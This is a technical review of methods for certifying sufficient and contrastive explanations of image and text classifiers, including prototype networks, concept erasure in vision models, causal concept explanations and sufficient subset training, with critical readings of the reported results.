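For top-k explanations, the program adds prototypes in order of activation until no rival class can win. For explanations made of pairs, it makes two passes.

1. In the forward pass, add the closest patch–prototype pair that is not yet in the set.
2. Recompute the limits on all activations and run the worst-case check against each rival class. Return to step 1 until no rival can win.
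3. In the backward pass, run the deletion algorithm on the pairs, using the same check.

The appendix to Soria and colleagues' preprint describes a variant that assigns pairs to the patches in turn, so that one patch doesn't take up most of the explanation while others have no limits.

Each check only adds and compares known distances, so the program never calls a verifier. The number of steps grows with the square of the explanation's length. The program also doesn't need to analyse the encoder, because the limits hold for any patches with the listed distances, whether or not an image produces them.

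### How large the explanations are

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections. The table gives the average size of an explanation, first for correct predictions and then for incorrect ones. Size is the number of prototypes for top-k and the number of pairs for the other two methods. The figures for pairs come from five random images per class, except on CIFAR-10.

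| Images | Accuracy | Top-k | Triangle | Hypersphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98% | 8.8 / none sampled | 6.2 / none sampled | 675 / none sampled |
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 36.9 / 61.9 | 6.6 / 19.4 | 8.9 / 28.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62% | 868 / 941 | 277 / 394 | 574 / 820 |
| Oxford Flowers | 72% | 194 / 526 | 395 / 974 | over two days |
| Oxford Pets | 82% | 67.9 / 123 | 749 / 18,130 | over two days |
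| Stanford Cars | 90% | 12.3 / 141 | 992 / 31,634 | over two days |
| CUB200 birds | 84% | 217 / 352 | 671 / 98,000 | over two days |

The CUB200 network has 2,000 prototypes and 49 patches, or 98,000 possible pairs. For the misclassified birds, the program returned every pair, which is as trivial as a sufficient reason that fixes all the units. The same happened on Oxford Pets.

Several table entries need caution, including the top-k average for CIFAR-100. To compare top-k explanations with hypersphere ones, the paper multiplies each top-k size by the number of patches, because an activation is a maximum over all patches. The CIFAR-100 network has only one patch, so its average should remain 896.6. Both the preprint and the AAAI version instead give 672.9, which is the hypersphere average from the same row and looks like a copying error. With 896.6, the hypersphere explanations would be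 smaller on average than the top-k ones, but the table shows a tie.

The overall hypersphere average for CIFAR-10 is also doubtful. The paper gives 20.2, but at 83% accuracy, averages of 8.9 for correctly classified images and 28.8 for misclassified ones would combine to about 12. According to the text, misclassified flower images require all possible pairs, which would be 16,320 with ten prototypes per class, far above the 974 in the table. The MNIST network has 16 patches, so its figure of 6.2 pairs is hard to reconcile with the later paper *Beyond $L_2$*, where Soria and colleagues give the number of patches as the minimum size of such an explanation.

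Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading for these networks, because top-k explanations average more than ten prototypes on every collection except MNIST. These averages don't establish that, especially for correctly classified cars, where the average is only 12.3 and many individual explanations may need ten or fewer. The evidence is stronger for birds. *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, an October 2025 workshop paper by Soria, Chihani and colleagues, found that ten prototypes were never enough for a CUB200 network with 68% accuracy, and that its explanations needed 427 on average.

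Even there, the check shows only that some combination of activations within the limits would change the class, and there may be no image that produces that combination. The top ten prototypes therefore lack a certificate, but showing that they mislead would require finding an image with the same top ten and a different class.

### Explanation size as a sign of error

In every row with both figures, incorrect predictions have larger explanations than correct ones. The gap in top-k size ranges from 8% on CIFAR-100 to a factor of eleven on Stanford Cars. Soria and colleagues suggest that explanation size could measure the model's uncertainty, and they cite earlier work by Wu and colleagues that used it to detect unfamiliar inputs.

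Part of the pattern probably comes from the margin, the difference between the scores of the predicted class and its closest rival. When the margin is small, a small variation in the free units can change the prediction, so the explanation has to fix more units. Wrong answers often have small margins. But the margin can be calculated directly from the class scores, without an explanation. The paper doesn't compare explanation size with the margin, or report how well a threshold on size would separate right answers from wrong ones, so it remains unclear whether size provides any information that the margin doesn't.

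### Minimal relative to the limits

Soria and colleagues call their top-k explanations cardinality-minimal and their sets of pairs subset-minimal. Both claims need qualification.

The top-k program adds prototypes in order of activation, so it finds the smallest $k$ for which this kind of explanation passes the check. Another kind of explanation can be shorter. In the penguin example, "royal beak at 8, and nothing else above 3" guarantees the decision, because the top-2 explanation uses the neck patch only to set that limit.

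For pairs, minimality means that the check fails if any one pair is removed. As with any incomplete verifier, a failed check may only mean that the limits are too loose. The limits on a single distance can be wider than necessary, as in the plane. The check also lets every prototype take its worst value at the same time, even when no patches could produce all those values together. Soria and colleagues write in their preprint that they sometimes widened the limits to be safe, because existing Python libraries make noticeable errors when computing distances, and that this may have affected the sizes.

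With the hypersphere method, even this weaker form of minimality can fail, because the backward pass never retests a pair it has marked as necessary. The appendix justifies this by assuming that if a set fails the check, all of its subsets fail too. That is true for the triangle limits, which can only tighten as pairs are added, but not for the hypersphere limits as defined. For example, in the plane, listing only the prototype at (0, 0) shows that the patch is at least 10 away from (15, 0). Adding the one at (6, 0) moves the centre of the ball and lowers that limit to 8. If the decision is safe only when the distance is at least 9, the smaller set passes and the larger one fails. Using the tightest limit that any subset of the listed pairs provides would solve this, as would computing the exact limits.

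None of this affects sufficiency, provided the limits are correct.

### Is it the network or the method?

Soria and colleagues attribute the large explanations to prototype networks rather than to their own method. They argue that these networks need many components to guarantee a decision, which weakens the claim that the networks are interpretable by design. In the workshop paper, they suggest that the cause may be a "disorganized" space of representations, in which prototypes of different classes aren't clearly separated. Alternatively, the limits may be too loose to certify smaller sets.

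The method is at least partly responsible for the size of the largest explanations, as geometry shows. Subtracting the equations for two listed distances gives one linear equation for the patch's position, as it did in the plane. If a patch has $D$ coordinates, its distances to $D+1$ suitably chosen prototypes therefore determine its distance to every other prototype. At the widths that Chen and colleagues used, a patch needs at most 129 to 513 distances, depending on the width, so 49 patches need at most 6,321 to 25,137 pairs. If the CUB200 network has one of these widths, most of its 98,000 pairs are unnecessary, though even 6,321 would be far too many for a person to read.

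A direct way to separate the two causes is to change the limits on one network, then apply one rule to different networks. In *Beyond $L_2$*, Soria and colleagues make both kinds of comparison. They extend the method to other prototype networks, including TesNet, which compares directions instead of distances, and PIP-Net, which makes each patch's similarities add up to 1. If the listed similarities for a patch in PIP-Net are 0.7 and 0.2, no other prototype can exceed 0.1 there.

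Changing only the method made a large difference. The table gives the average number of pairs for the same network.

| Network and images | Triangle limits | Hypersphere limits |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, Oxford Flowers | 5,273 | 675 |
| ProtoPNet, Oxford Pets | 7,869 | 733 |
| ProtoPNet, CUB200 | 1,950 | 1,349 |
| TesNet, Oxford Flowers | 10,438 | 187 |

For TesNet, both methods use angles instead of straight-line distances. Explanation sizes vary greatly between images: with triangle limits, the standard deviation for ProtoPNet on CUB200 is 5,860. Hypersphere limits give much smaller sets here, but gave larger ones in the earlier paper wherever both methods finished. Neither limit is always tighter, so a program could compute both and keep the tighter one for each distance. But tighter limits can be slow. On CUB200, ProtoPNet's hypersphere explanations took 41 minutes on average, compared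 with one second for top-k, and both geometric methods timed out for TesNet.

Even without geometry, the choice of method affects how many prototypes an explanation needs. For PIP-Net on Oxford Pets, top-k explanations need 131 prototypes on average, while another rule needs 30. That rule starts from all the prototypes with a non-zero weight for the predicted class, which fixes that class's score exactly, and adds others only as needed to rule out rival classes.

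Explanation size also depends on the network. With the top-k rule on CUB200, explanations average 314 prototypes for ProtoPNet, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net, although all three networks have accuracies between 82% and 87%. Soria and colleagues conclude that networks with sparse, non-negative weights in the final layer suit formal explanation best. Results on the other datasets support this less clearly. On Oxford Pets, the top-k explanations are longer for PIP-Net than for ProtoPNet, at 131 prototypes against 99. Absolute sizes also depend on how many prototypes each network has. ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, and its explanations use only 67 on CUB200, but that is 30% of its total.

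These comparisons show that both causes contribute, but not how much each contributes to a particular explanation. To find out, one could take a certified set, remove one pair, and search for patches that keep all the remaining distances but change the class. If such patches exist, the remaining distances don't settle the head's output, so the pair is needed. If an exact calculation proves that none exist, the pair was included only because the limits were loose. If the search finds patches, one could then try to construct an image whose encoding contains them, since the definition requires the guarantee to hold only for representations that some image produces.

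## Finding sufficient and contrastive concepts by erasing them from a trained vision model

Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks have readable units because their designers built them in before training. Canizales and colleagues instead look for concepts in an ordinary image classifier after it has been trained. They erase chosen concepts from an image's representation, rerun the head, and check whether the predicted class changes.

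### From an image to a second run of the head

The method assumes that networks represent concepts as directions, which is at best approximately true. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, pasted two ImageNet pictures into one and compared CLIP's vector for the combined picture with a weighted sum of its vectors for the originals. The best-fitting weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average, but the sum had a cosine similarity of only 0.76 to the combined picture's vector.

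Canizales and colleagues test a set of concepts in four steps.

1. Put the word for each concept into dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a harbour", and average the vectors that CLIP's text encoder gives them. The result is the concept vector.
2. Encode the image with the vision model and carry its representation $z$ into CLIP's space with a linear map $Wz + d$, fitted by least squares on training images.
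3. Erase the chosen concepts from the vector in CLIP's space.
4. Carry the result back with a second linear map, fitted in the other direction, and run the vision model's head on it.

CLIP places images and captions in separate regions of its space, so the method first subtracts each group's average vector from the vectors in that group. Using captions removes the need to label images with concepts. Ramaswamy showed in *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) that when a method learns concepts from labelled images, its explanations depend heavily on which images are used.

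The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine between the image's vector and the concept vector. After the subtraction, a negative cosine means roughly that the image resembles the concept less than an average image does. Explanations include the sign. For example, one explanation for cars is that "flight" is negative.

### The claim

Let $b$ be a list of zeros and ones with one entry per concept, where 1 keeps the concept and 0 erases it. A set $S$ of concepts is sufficient for the class $k$ of an image with representation $z$ if

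$$\forall b \in \{0,1\}^n:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{j \in S} b_j = 1\Big) \Rightarrow \mathrm{head}(\mathrm{erase}(z, b)) = k.$$

A set of concepts can change the decision if erasing some or all of its concepts, and no others, makes the model predict another class. Subset-minimal sufficient sets are called concept-based abductive explanations, and subset-minimal sets that can change the decision are called concept-based contrastive explanations.

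For one picture of a ship, the method found that keeping the concept "harbour" was enough for the model to answer "ship". Both kinds of claim apply only to a single image, because a different picture of a ship has a different $z$. They are also narrower than a claim over a box of concept scores, because no erasure pattern makes "harbour" stronger than it already is in the image.

### Three ways to erase

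Canizales and colleagues compare three erasure methods. They propose the first themselves, under the name Ortho. It finds the vector closest to $z$ that has no component along the erased concepts and the same projection as before on every other concept. If the columns of $C$ are the concept vectors, and $t$ lists the wanted projections, with zeros for erased concepts, the solution is

$$r = z - C G^{+}(C^\top z - t), \qquad G = C^\top C,$$

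where $G^+$ is the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when there is one.

Suppose there are two concepts in the plane, $c_1 = (1, 0)$ and $c_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and an image at $z = (1, 1)$. The image's projections onto them are 1 and 1.4. Erasing $c_1$ sets the first coordinate to 0. Ortho keeps the projection onto $c_2$ at 1.4, so the second coordinate $y$ must satisfy $0.8y = 1.4$, and the result is (0, 1.75). The second coordinate rises from 1 to 1.75 because the two concepts overlap, even though $c_1$ has no component along it.

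This side effect grows as the two concepts overlap more. Canizales and colleagues drop one of any two words whose vectors have a cosine above 0.9. At a cosine of exactly 0.9, the same calculation would move the image to about (0, 3.06). Ortho also preserves projections, while the definition of strength uses cosines. In the example, the image's cosine with $c_2$ falls from 0.99 to 0.80 although its projection onto $c_2$ stays at 1.4.

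The second method is SpLiCE, by Bhalla and colleagues. It writes the image's vector $z$ as a sum of a few concept vectors (the columns of $C$) with non-negative weights $w$, deletes the weights of the erased concepts, and adds up the rest. To find the weights, a solver minimises $\|z - Cw\|_2^2 + \lambda\|w\|_1$, the form given in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), where a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer concepts. Bhalla and colleagues exclude negative weights because most concepts, such as "tiger", have no meaningful opposite.

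In the example, $z = 0.25c_1 + 1.25c_2$ exactly, so deleting $c_1$ leaves $1.25c_2 = (0.75, 1)$.

| What happens to $c_1$ | Result | Projection on $c_1$ | Projection on $c_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 |
| simple subtraction of its component | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Ortho | (0, 1.75) | 0 | 1.4 |
| SpLiCE, exact decomposition | (0.75, 1) | 0.75 | 1.25 |

SpLiCE leaves most of the "erased" concept in place because $c_2$ points partly the same way. Its sum is also only an approximation of the original vector, so the representation changes even when no concept is erased. For the VGG19 models in the experiments, this change alone often altered the predicted class. In those cases even the set of all concepts is not sufficient, so Canizales and colleagues dropped SpLiCE for those models.

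The third method comes from *LEACE* (2023). It needs many images labelled for whether they contain the concept, and replaces $z$ with

$$r = z - W^{+} P\, W (z - \mathbb{E}[z]).$$

Here $W$ rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, and $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a yes/no concept has at most one such direction. After the erasure, images with and without the concept have the same average vector. This is provably equivalent to no linear predictor of the concept achieving a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.

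That theorem is the only guarantee among the three methods that the concept is gone, and it applies to a population of images. It doesn't cover what remains in any single image, and a non-linear classifier may still detect the concept. Canizales and colleagues estimated the averages and correlations from 500 images in a 512-dimensional space, so the guarantee is approximate at best for new images.

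The explanations depend heavily on the choice of method. For each of three groups of correctly classified images, the table shows the contrastive explanation that applied to the most images in the group.

| Images and model | Ortho | SpLiCE | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, ResNet18 | drive, no flight, no animal, no wild, no hunter, no farm (19%) | civic (47%) | wheel, no barrier (89%) |
| Frogs, CLIP | reptile, insect, snail, no pigeon, no beef, no wheat (10%) | reptile (99%) | insect, no monarch (78%) |
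| Deer, CLIP | wildlife, hunting, rack, forest (24%) | goat (41%) | hunting (58%) |

With SpLiCE, removing "reptile" alone changes the model's answer for nearly every frog image. With Ortho, six concepts have to be removed, and the most common set of six applies to only a tenth of the images. This is probably because Ortho keeps related concepts at full strength, so "insect" and "snail" still support the answer after "reptile" is erased. The other two methods let related concepts weaken along with the erased one. Both are reasonable interpretations of "without the reptile", so a concept explanation is incomplete unless it specifies the erasure method.

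### One check in place of exponentially many

With 300 concepts, a candidate set $S$ of two leaves $2^{298}$ patterns of erased and kept concepts to check. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the head is monotone, meaning that if some pattern gives the original class, restoring an erased concept never changes the class. It is then enough to run the head once with everything outside $S$ erased. If that run gives the original class, so does every other pattern, because each can be reached by restoring erased concepts one at a time.

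They tested the assumption with Ortho. For each of ten groups of images, they took the 50 explanations that applied to the most images, chose five images for each, and restored ten random concepts one at a time. For sufficient sets, the class stayed the same in 52.5% of the checks for rivers that a ResNet18 mistook for crops, 72.2% for cars, and 99.1% for lakes that a VGG19 mistook for pasture. Two groups had too few images for this test. For contrastive sets, the corresponding figures ranged from 72.0% to 93.9%.

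Canizales and colleagues take these rates as support for the assumption "in a probabilistic sense". They also argue that their test is hard because it stays near complete erasure, where the representation is furthest from the original. But each failed check is a pattern that keeps the whole set and still changes the class, which refutes the explanation the check started from. For the rivers, nearly half of the checks failed. Each reported sufficient set was tested at one pattern, and the sets were not certified for any of the groups.

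Monotonicity matters less for contrastive explanations. Suppose $C$ is a subset-minimal set of concepts that can change the decision, and some pattern changes it by erasing only concepts in $C$. The concepts that pattern erases also form a decision-changing set, so by minimality they are all of $C$. It is therefore enough to check the single pattern that erases exactly $C$, whether or not the head is monotone. Canizales and colleagues prove this and conclude that their algorithms for contrastive sets remain correct when monotonicity fails.

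That conclusion is slightly too strong. The theorem requires that no subset of $C$ changes the class, and $C$ has $2^{|C|}$ subsets. The shrinking procedure is the deletion algorithm, which can stop too early without monotonicity, as it did on the head that tests for an odd number of concepts. A set it returns does change the class when erased, but it may not be minimal.

### An exact check for linear heads

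For Ortho the assumption may be unnecessary. The formula above can be rearranged so that erasing a set $E$ of concepts gives

$$r = z - \sum_{j \in E} v_j, \qquad v_j = (c_j \cdot z)\, C G^{+} e_j,$$

where $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Each concept takes away its own fixed vector, whichever others go with it. In the example, $v_1 = (1, -0.75)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1.75)$.

If the head is linear, every $v_j$ also takes a fixed amount $a_{\ell j}$ off the predicted class's lead over a rival class $\ell$. Some of these amounts are negative, because erasing a concept can help the predicted class. The worst pattern for a given rival erases exactly the free concepts with positive amounts. So if $m_\ell$ is the lead with nothing erased, $S$ is sufficient exactly when, for every rival,

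$$m_\ell - \sum_{j \notin S} \max(0, a_{\ell j}) > 0.$$

This is the same calculation as for a linear concept bottleneck. Suppose the head outputs "yes" when the second coordinate plus 0.5 is above zero.

| Erased | Representation | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 1) | 1.5 | yes |
| $c_1$ | (0, 1.75) | 2.25 | yes |
| $c_2$ | (1, −0.75) | −0.25 | no |
| both | (0, 0) | 0.5 | yes |

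The single check erases both concepts, and because the output is still "yes", it reports the empty set as sufficient. The exact sum finds the pattern that erases only $c_2$, which scores $1.5 - 1.75 = -0.25$, and correctly reports $\{c_2\}$ as the only subset-minimal sufficient reason. Because the score is linear, a positive result also covers partial erasure, where a concept loses only some of its strength.

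Ordinary classifiers can meet this condition. CLIP used as a classifier picks the class vector with the highest cosine similarity, which amounts to comparing weighted sums, and the VGG19 models are cut at their second-to-last layer, so only one linear layer remains. The sum would be exact for these models as long as nothing rescales the vector between the erasure and the head. With ten classes, certifying a set would take nine short sums. Canizales and colleagues use the single check throughout, so we don't yet know how much longer the explanations would be with the exact check.

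### Listing explanations for one image and for many

Three algorithms search for the sets. NaiveEnum tries each concept alone and then every pair, but no larger sets, so 300 concepts give 45,150 candidates. XpEnum uses the hitting-set duality to propose a minimal set that hits every contrastive explanation found so far, then checks whether the proposal is sufficient. If it is, XpEnum shrinks it to a sufficient reason. If not, the concepts outside the proposal can change the decision, and XpEnum shrinks those to a new contrastive explanation. Canizales and colleagues stop it after 250 rounds.

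XpSatEnum works on groups of images that the model treats alike, such as all correctly classified deer or all misclassified trucks. It pools the explanations XpEnum found for the individual images, tests each explanation on every other image in the group, and shrinks it where it holds. Counting how many images each explanation applies to then shows patterns across the group without an exhaustive search of every image.

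They ran the algorithms on five classifiers:

| Model | Images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without further training | both collections | 150 |
| ResNet18 | RIVAL10 (animals and vehicles) | 300 |
| ResNet18 | EuroSAT (satellite images of land use) | 300 |
| VGG19 | RIVAL10 | 200 |
| VGG19 | EuroSAT | 200 |

The words come from captions of everyday photographs. Removing function words, near-duplicates and words too close to the class names left 1,500 candidates. For each model, they kept the words with the highest average strength, positive or negative. To decide how many were enough, they erased all the kept words and counted how often the class changed. For CLIP, erasing 150 words changed the class for at least three quarters of the images with every erasure method. Getting the same result with the most frequent words would have taken 650.

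A single image can have a great many explanations. These are the averages per image with Ortho.

| Images | Kind | XpEnum | XpSatEnum | NaiveEnum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, ResNet18 | sufficient | 42.5 | 547.7 | 216.2 |
| | contrastive | 8.0 | 1,601.7 | 3.5 |
| Trucks taken for other things, ResNet18 | sufficient | 28.6 | 87.7 | 614.4 |
| | contrastive | 7.1 | 45.8 | 400.9 |
| Cats, VGG19 | sufficient | 62.6 | 713.6 | 167.0 |
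| | contrastive | 7.1 | 336.8 | 48.1 |
| Lakes taken for pasture, VGG19 | sufficient | 194.9 | 10,233.8 | 3.8 |
| | contrastive | 51.6 | 665.0 | 464.7 |

Some of these sets cannot be minimal for every image they are listed for. For the lakes, {fog, smoke, comet, duck} is listed as a sufficient reason for 96% of the images and {fog, smoke} for 56%. At least 52% of the images must therefore have both, and for those images the larger set is not minimal because it contains the smaller one. Among crops that CLIP classifies as highways, the contrastive sets {solar, court} and {solar} apply to 92% and 51%, so they overlap on at least 43%. Failures of monotonicity could produce such pairs. NaiveEnum as printed could also produce them, because it never extends a set it has accepted but can still reach {solar, court} by adding "solar" to "court".

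Speed depends mostly on the erasure method. For a group of 700 images, XpEnum took 5 to 10 minutes with Ortho or SpLiCE, and NaiveEnum took an hour and a half to two hours. XpSatEnum averaged five hours with Ortho. LEACE needs a new matrix for every combination of concepts, so XpEnum often reached the ten-hour limit with it before finding any sufficient reason. NaiveEnum also found almost none with LEACE, because keeping only two concepts was rarely enough. The results for LEACE are therefore nearly all contrastive.

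### A few explanations for most images

A few explanations apply to most of the images in a group, so the length of the lists matters less. In the four groups that Canizales and colleagues discuss in most detail, at least one erasure method needed five or fewer explanations to cover every image, and the next best usually needed ten or fewer. Explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than longer ones. When several groups were mixed, each explanation covered a smaller share of the images, as expected if explanations are specific to a group.

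They also split each group at random into two halves and compared the most frequent explanations in each. These mostly agreed, far more than expected by chance. The procedure therefore gives stable results on similar images, but the results could still be wrong, because both halves rely on the same concept vectors, maps and erasure method, and any systematic error in those would appear in both. No independent group seems to have repeated the experiments since the paper appeared in May 2026.

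Canizales and colleagues also computed coverage only on images whose predicted class changes when the whole vocabulary is erased, under every erasure method they used for that model. This excludes images that the model classifies using something outside the vocabulary.

Information outside the vocabulary also contributes to the predictions on the remaining images. Ortho changes a vector only along the directions that the concept vectors span. CLIP's space has 512 dimensions, so with 300 concepts at least 212 dimensions keep their present values in every pattern. A sufficient set of concepts is therefore sufficient together with these unchanged dimensions, much like a concept bottleneck with a side channel.

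### Fairies in the fields

Some of the most widely applicable explanations are strange. When CLIP correctly classifies satellite images as annual crops, the top five explanations include {fairy} and {coal}. For ships, the top five include {boat, sausage, wreck, sea}. For VGG19, the explanations for annual crops are {modest}, {memorial}, {jacket} and {ghost}, each of which applies to at least 86% of the images.

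Canizales and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3 Pro sort the vocabulary into relevant and irrelevant words for each group. Most explanations were wholly or partly plausible by this standard, and the researchers propose using the implausible ones to detect models that rely on irrelevant cues. This works when a person can confirm the cue by looking, as with water in pictures of ships. But satellite images of fields don't contain fairies. It is more likely that the direction CLIP's text encoder assigns to "fairy" happens to correlate with something about such images, and that the word doesn't describe what the model uses.

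They give a similar explanation for pairs such as "bay" positive and "velvet" negative for ships. "Bay" is also a colour of horse, and they suggest that the negative "velvet" rules out the animal sense. It may, but the experiments would give the same results if "velvet" were just another direction in which ships score below average.

To check the linear maps, Canizales and colleagues trained separate linear detectors for "horns" and "wings" on the vision models' own representations, which gives direct evidence of how well the names fit. For a ResNet18, the horn detector gave 0.77 on a set of images, 0.65 after the representations were mapped to CLIP's space and back, and 0.42 when "horns" was erased along the way. Erasure therefore left nearly two thirds of the signal that remained after mapping. The ratio was about the same for CLIP and VGG19, though for VGG19 the mapping alone had already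 cut the signal from 0.99 to 0.44. All three models passed the check because it required only that erasure lower the reading. Canizales and colleagues suspect that VGG19's many implausible explanations are due to the poor fit of its map, which goes from 4,096 dimensions to 512.

Finally, Canizales and colleagues tried removing concepts from the pictures themselves. For example, erasing "sea" and "freight" from the representation of ship pictures had changed the class, so they used an image generator to paint over the sea and the freight. Across all such edits, 96% of the pictures kept their original class. The encoder's output still indicated that the missing concepts were present, and the researchers conclude that the encoder infers them from context. Alternatively, the "sea" direction may partly respond to the ship itself. Either way, the contrastive explanation predicts how the head classifies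 an altered vector, but in these cases it poorly predicted how the model classifies an altered picture.

### Sufficiency as a probability

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, change the picture from the start and leave the hidden representation alone. They ask how likely a changed concept is to produce a different answer:

$$P\big(\hat y_{\mathrm{do}(c = c')} = \hat y' \mid x, \hat y\big).$$

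Here $x$ is the image, $\hat y$ is the current answer and $\hat y'$ is a different one. The term $\mathrm{do}(c = c')$ means setting a concept $c$ to a new value $c'$ and letting the effects follow. Despite its name, the "probability of sufficiency" is closer to a contrastive explanation than to a sufficient reason, because it concerns what would be enough to change the decision.

The calculation needs a causal model of how the concepts influence each other, and a generator that redraws the image to match the changed concepts. Bjøru and colleagues tried it on a classifier that labels celebrity photographs as young or old. Among people it labelled young who didn't have grey hair, adding grey hair changed the label with probability 0.318. The figure was 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women. Adding glasses almost never changed the label (0.002). Making the person old, which in the causal model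 also makes grey hair and glasses more likely, changed it with probability 0.972.

Accounting for how a change in one concept affects the others can alter the result. In a second classifier, which predicts whether someone looks attractive, adding makeup to young women it had rated unattractive changed the answer with probability 0.410 when these effects were included, and 0.353 when the concepts were treated as independent. Erasing a concept from a vector doesn't account for these effects, because the other concepts either keep their strength, as in Ortho, or change in a way that depends only on the geometry.

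The altered image passes through the whole network, so the result covers the encoder as well as the head, but it depends on different assumptions. A language model helped to choose the direction of the causal arrows, and the generator drew grey hair less convincingly than other changes, which Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge may have contributed to the changed answers. The method estimates all its probabilities from generated pictures and doesn't check the worst case, so it can show that grey hair often matters to this classifier but can't guarantee any single decision.

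## Training a network to output its own short sufficient reason

All the methods so far search for an explanation after the network has been trained, and the search is often slow. In the paper that contains the hardness theorems (ICLR 2025), Bassan and colleagues avoid this search by training a network to output a small sufficient set along with each prediction. They call this sufficient subset training (SST). Their experiments select pixels and words, but the procedure could also select hidden units.

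### Two outputs and a second pass

The network $h$ has two outputs that share the same hidden layers. The first, $h_1(x)$, gives the class scores. The second, $h_2(x)$, gives every input feature a selection score between 0 and 1. The features that reach a threshold $\tau$, normally 0.5, form the explanation:

$$S = \{i : h_2(x)_i \ge \tau\}.$$

During training, each input goes through the network twice. The first pass produces a prediction and a set $S$. The program then builds a masked input $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$, which keeps the features in $S$ and gives all the others new values $z$, and runs the network on that. If the predicted class is the same, $S$ has passed one test of sufficiency. Training minimises the sum

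$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}.$$

The prediction loss $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the usual cross-entropy penalty for wrong answers. The faithfulness loss $L_{\text{faith}}$ applies the same penalty to the masked input, with the network's first prediction as the right answer. The cardinality loss $L_{\text{card}} = \|h_2(x)\|_1$ is the sum of the selection scores, so it penalizes large sets. Without it, the network could always be faithful by selecting every feature. Bassan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and tune $\xi$.

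Each of the three kinds of sufficiency has its own way of choosing $z$. Baseline masking uses a fixed value, such as black for a pixel or the mask token for a word. Probabilistic masking draws the values at random. Robust masking uses an adversarial attack that starts at a random point near the input and takes ten small steps. Each step changes the free features in the direction that most increases the error. In the main experiments, the attack could move each free pixel by at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

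### Results on images and text

Bassan and colleagues compared robust masking with three methods that explain an ordinary network after training: Anchors, SIS and an image method they call gradient search. Each cell gives the average share of the image included in the explanation, the faithfulness and the time per explanation. Faithfulness is the share of test images for which the attack failed to change the class while $S$ stayed fixed.

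| Method | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98%, 97.51%, 0.11 s | 20.88%, 86.47%, 0.8 s | 20.29%, 88.94%, 119 s |
| SIS | 2.35%, 98.08%, 4.3 s | 0.87%, 84.64%, 195 s | 0.15%, 77.32%, 262 s |
| Gradient search | 40.36%, 97.56%, 1.1 s | 60.70%, 92.41%, 15 s | 78.97%, 90.92%, 267 s |
| SST | 1.42%, 99.28%, about $10^{-6}$ s | 12.99%, 90.43%, about $10^{-5}$ s | 0.46%, 80.88%, about $10^{-4}$ s |

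SST is by far the fastest, because the network outputs the explanation along with its prediction. Its sets are both the smallest and the most faithful only on MNIST. On ImageNet, Anchors and gradient search produce more faithful sets but keep far more of the image. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by 0.15 points on MNIST and fell by 1.96 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 points on ImageNet. Training took 30 minutes instead of 5 on MNIST, and about 80 hours instead of 21 on ImageNet.

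For text, they fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative (IMDB) and to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). The table gives the share of words kept and the faithfulness when the other words are replaced with mask tokens or random words.

| Method | IMDB: size | Mask tokens | Random words | SNLI: size | Mask tokens | Random words |
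|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.12% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 10% | 40.24% | 35.24% |
| SIS | 22.57% | 97.89% | 88.97% | 12.74% | 49.29% | 44.84% |
| SST, baseline masking | 28.96% | 98.05% | 75.7% | 39% | 95.88% | 44.81% |
| SST, probabilistic masking | 49.7% | 77.7% | 95.67% | 53.69% | 93.12% | 95.35% |

Accuracy fell by less than one point in every case. SST is clearly more faithful on SNLI, but on IMDB with mask tokens, SIS is about as faithful and uses fewer words.

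Smaller sets are generally less faithful. On MNIST with baseline masking, raising $\xi$ reduced both the size of the sets and their faithfulness. Size and faithfulness also vary with how large a change is allowed. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 0.05 gave sets of 0.91% with 95.09% faithfulness, while a limit of 0.5 gave sets of 31.99% with 68.05% faithfulness and lowered accuracy by 14 points. But set size didn't rise steadily between those limits, and the easiest limit, 0.01, gave sets of 10.2%. Size therefore depends on how training happened to go as well as on how strict the condition is.

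Selecting 2×2 blocks of pixels instead of single pixels made the MNIST results worse, increasing the size of the sets to 4.26% and lowering faithfulness to 90.53%. Bassan and colleagues had not retuned the training for blocks, so these results may understate what larger units can achieve.

### How much the selected pixels matter

All these faithfulness figures are tested rather than certified, since ten steps of an attack can miss a counterexample. In this test, the sets from Anchors and SIS passed for about 98% of the MNIST digits. But in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues used a verifier and found that most digit sets from the same two methods were not sufficient. The networks and test conditions differed, but a high pass rate against an attack is weak evidence of a high certified rate.

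The comparison also varies both the explanation method and the network being explained. Anchors, SIS and gradient search explained ordinary networks, whereas SST explained a network trained on attacked images. Such a network's prediction may stay the same even when every pixel changes by 0.12, in which case the empty set is sufficient. The published tables omit the obvious controls, which are the empty set and random sets of the same size.

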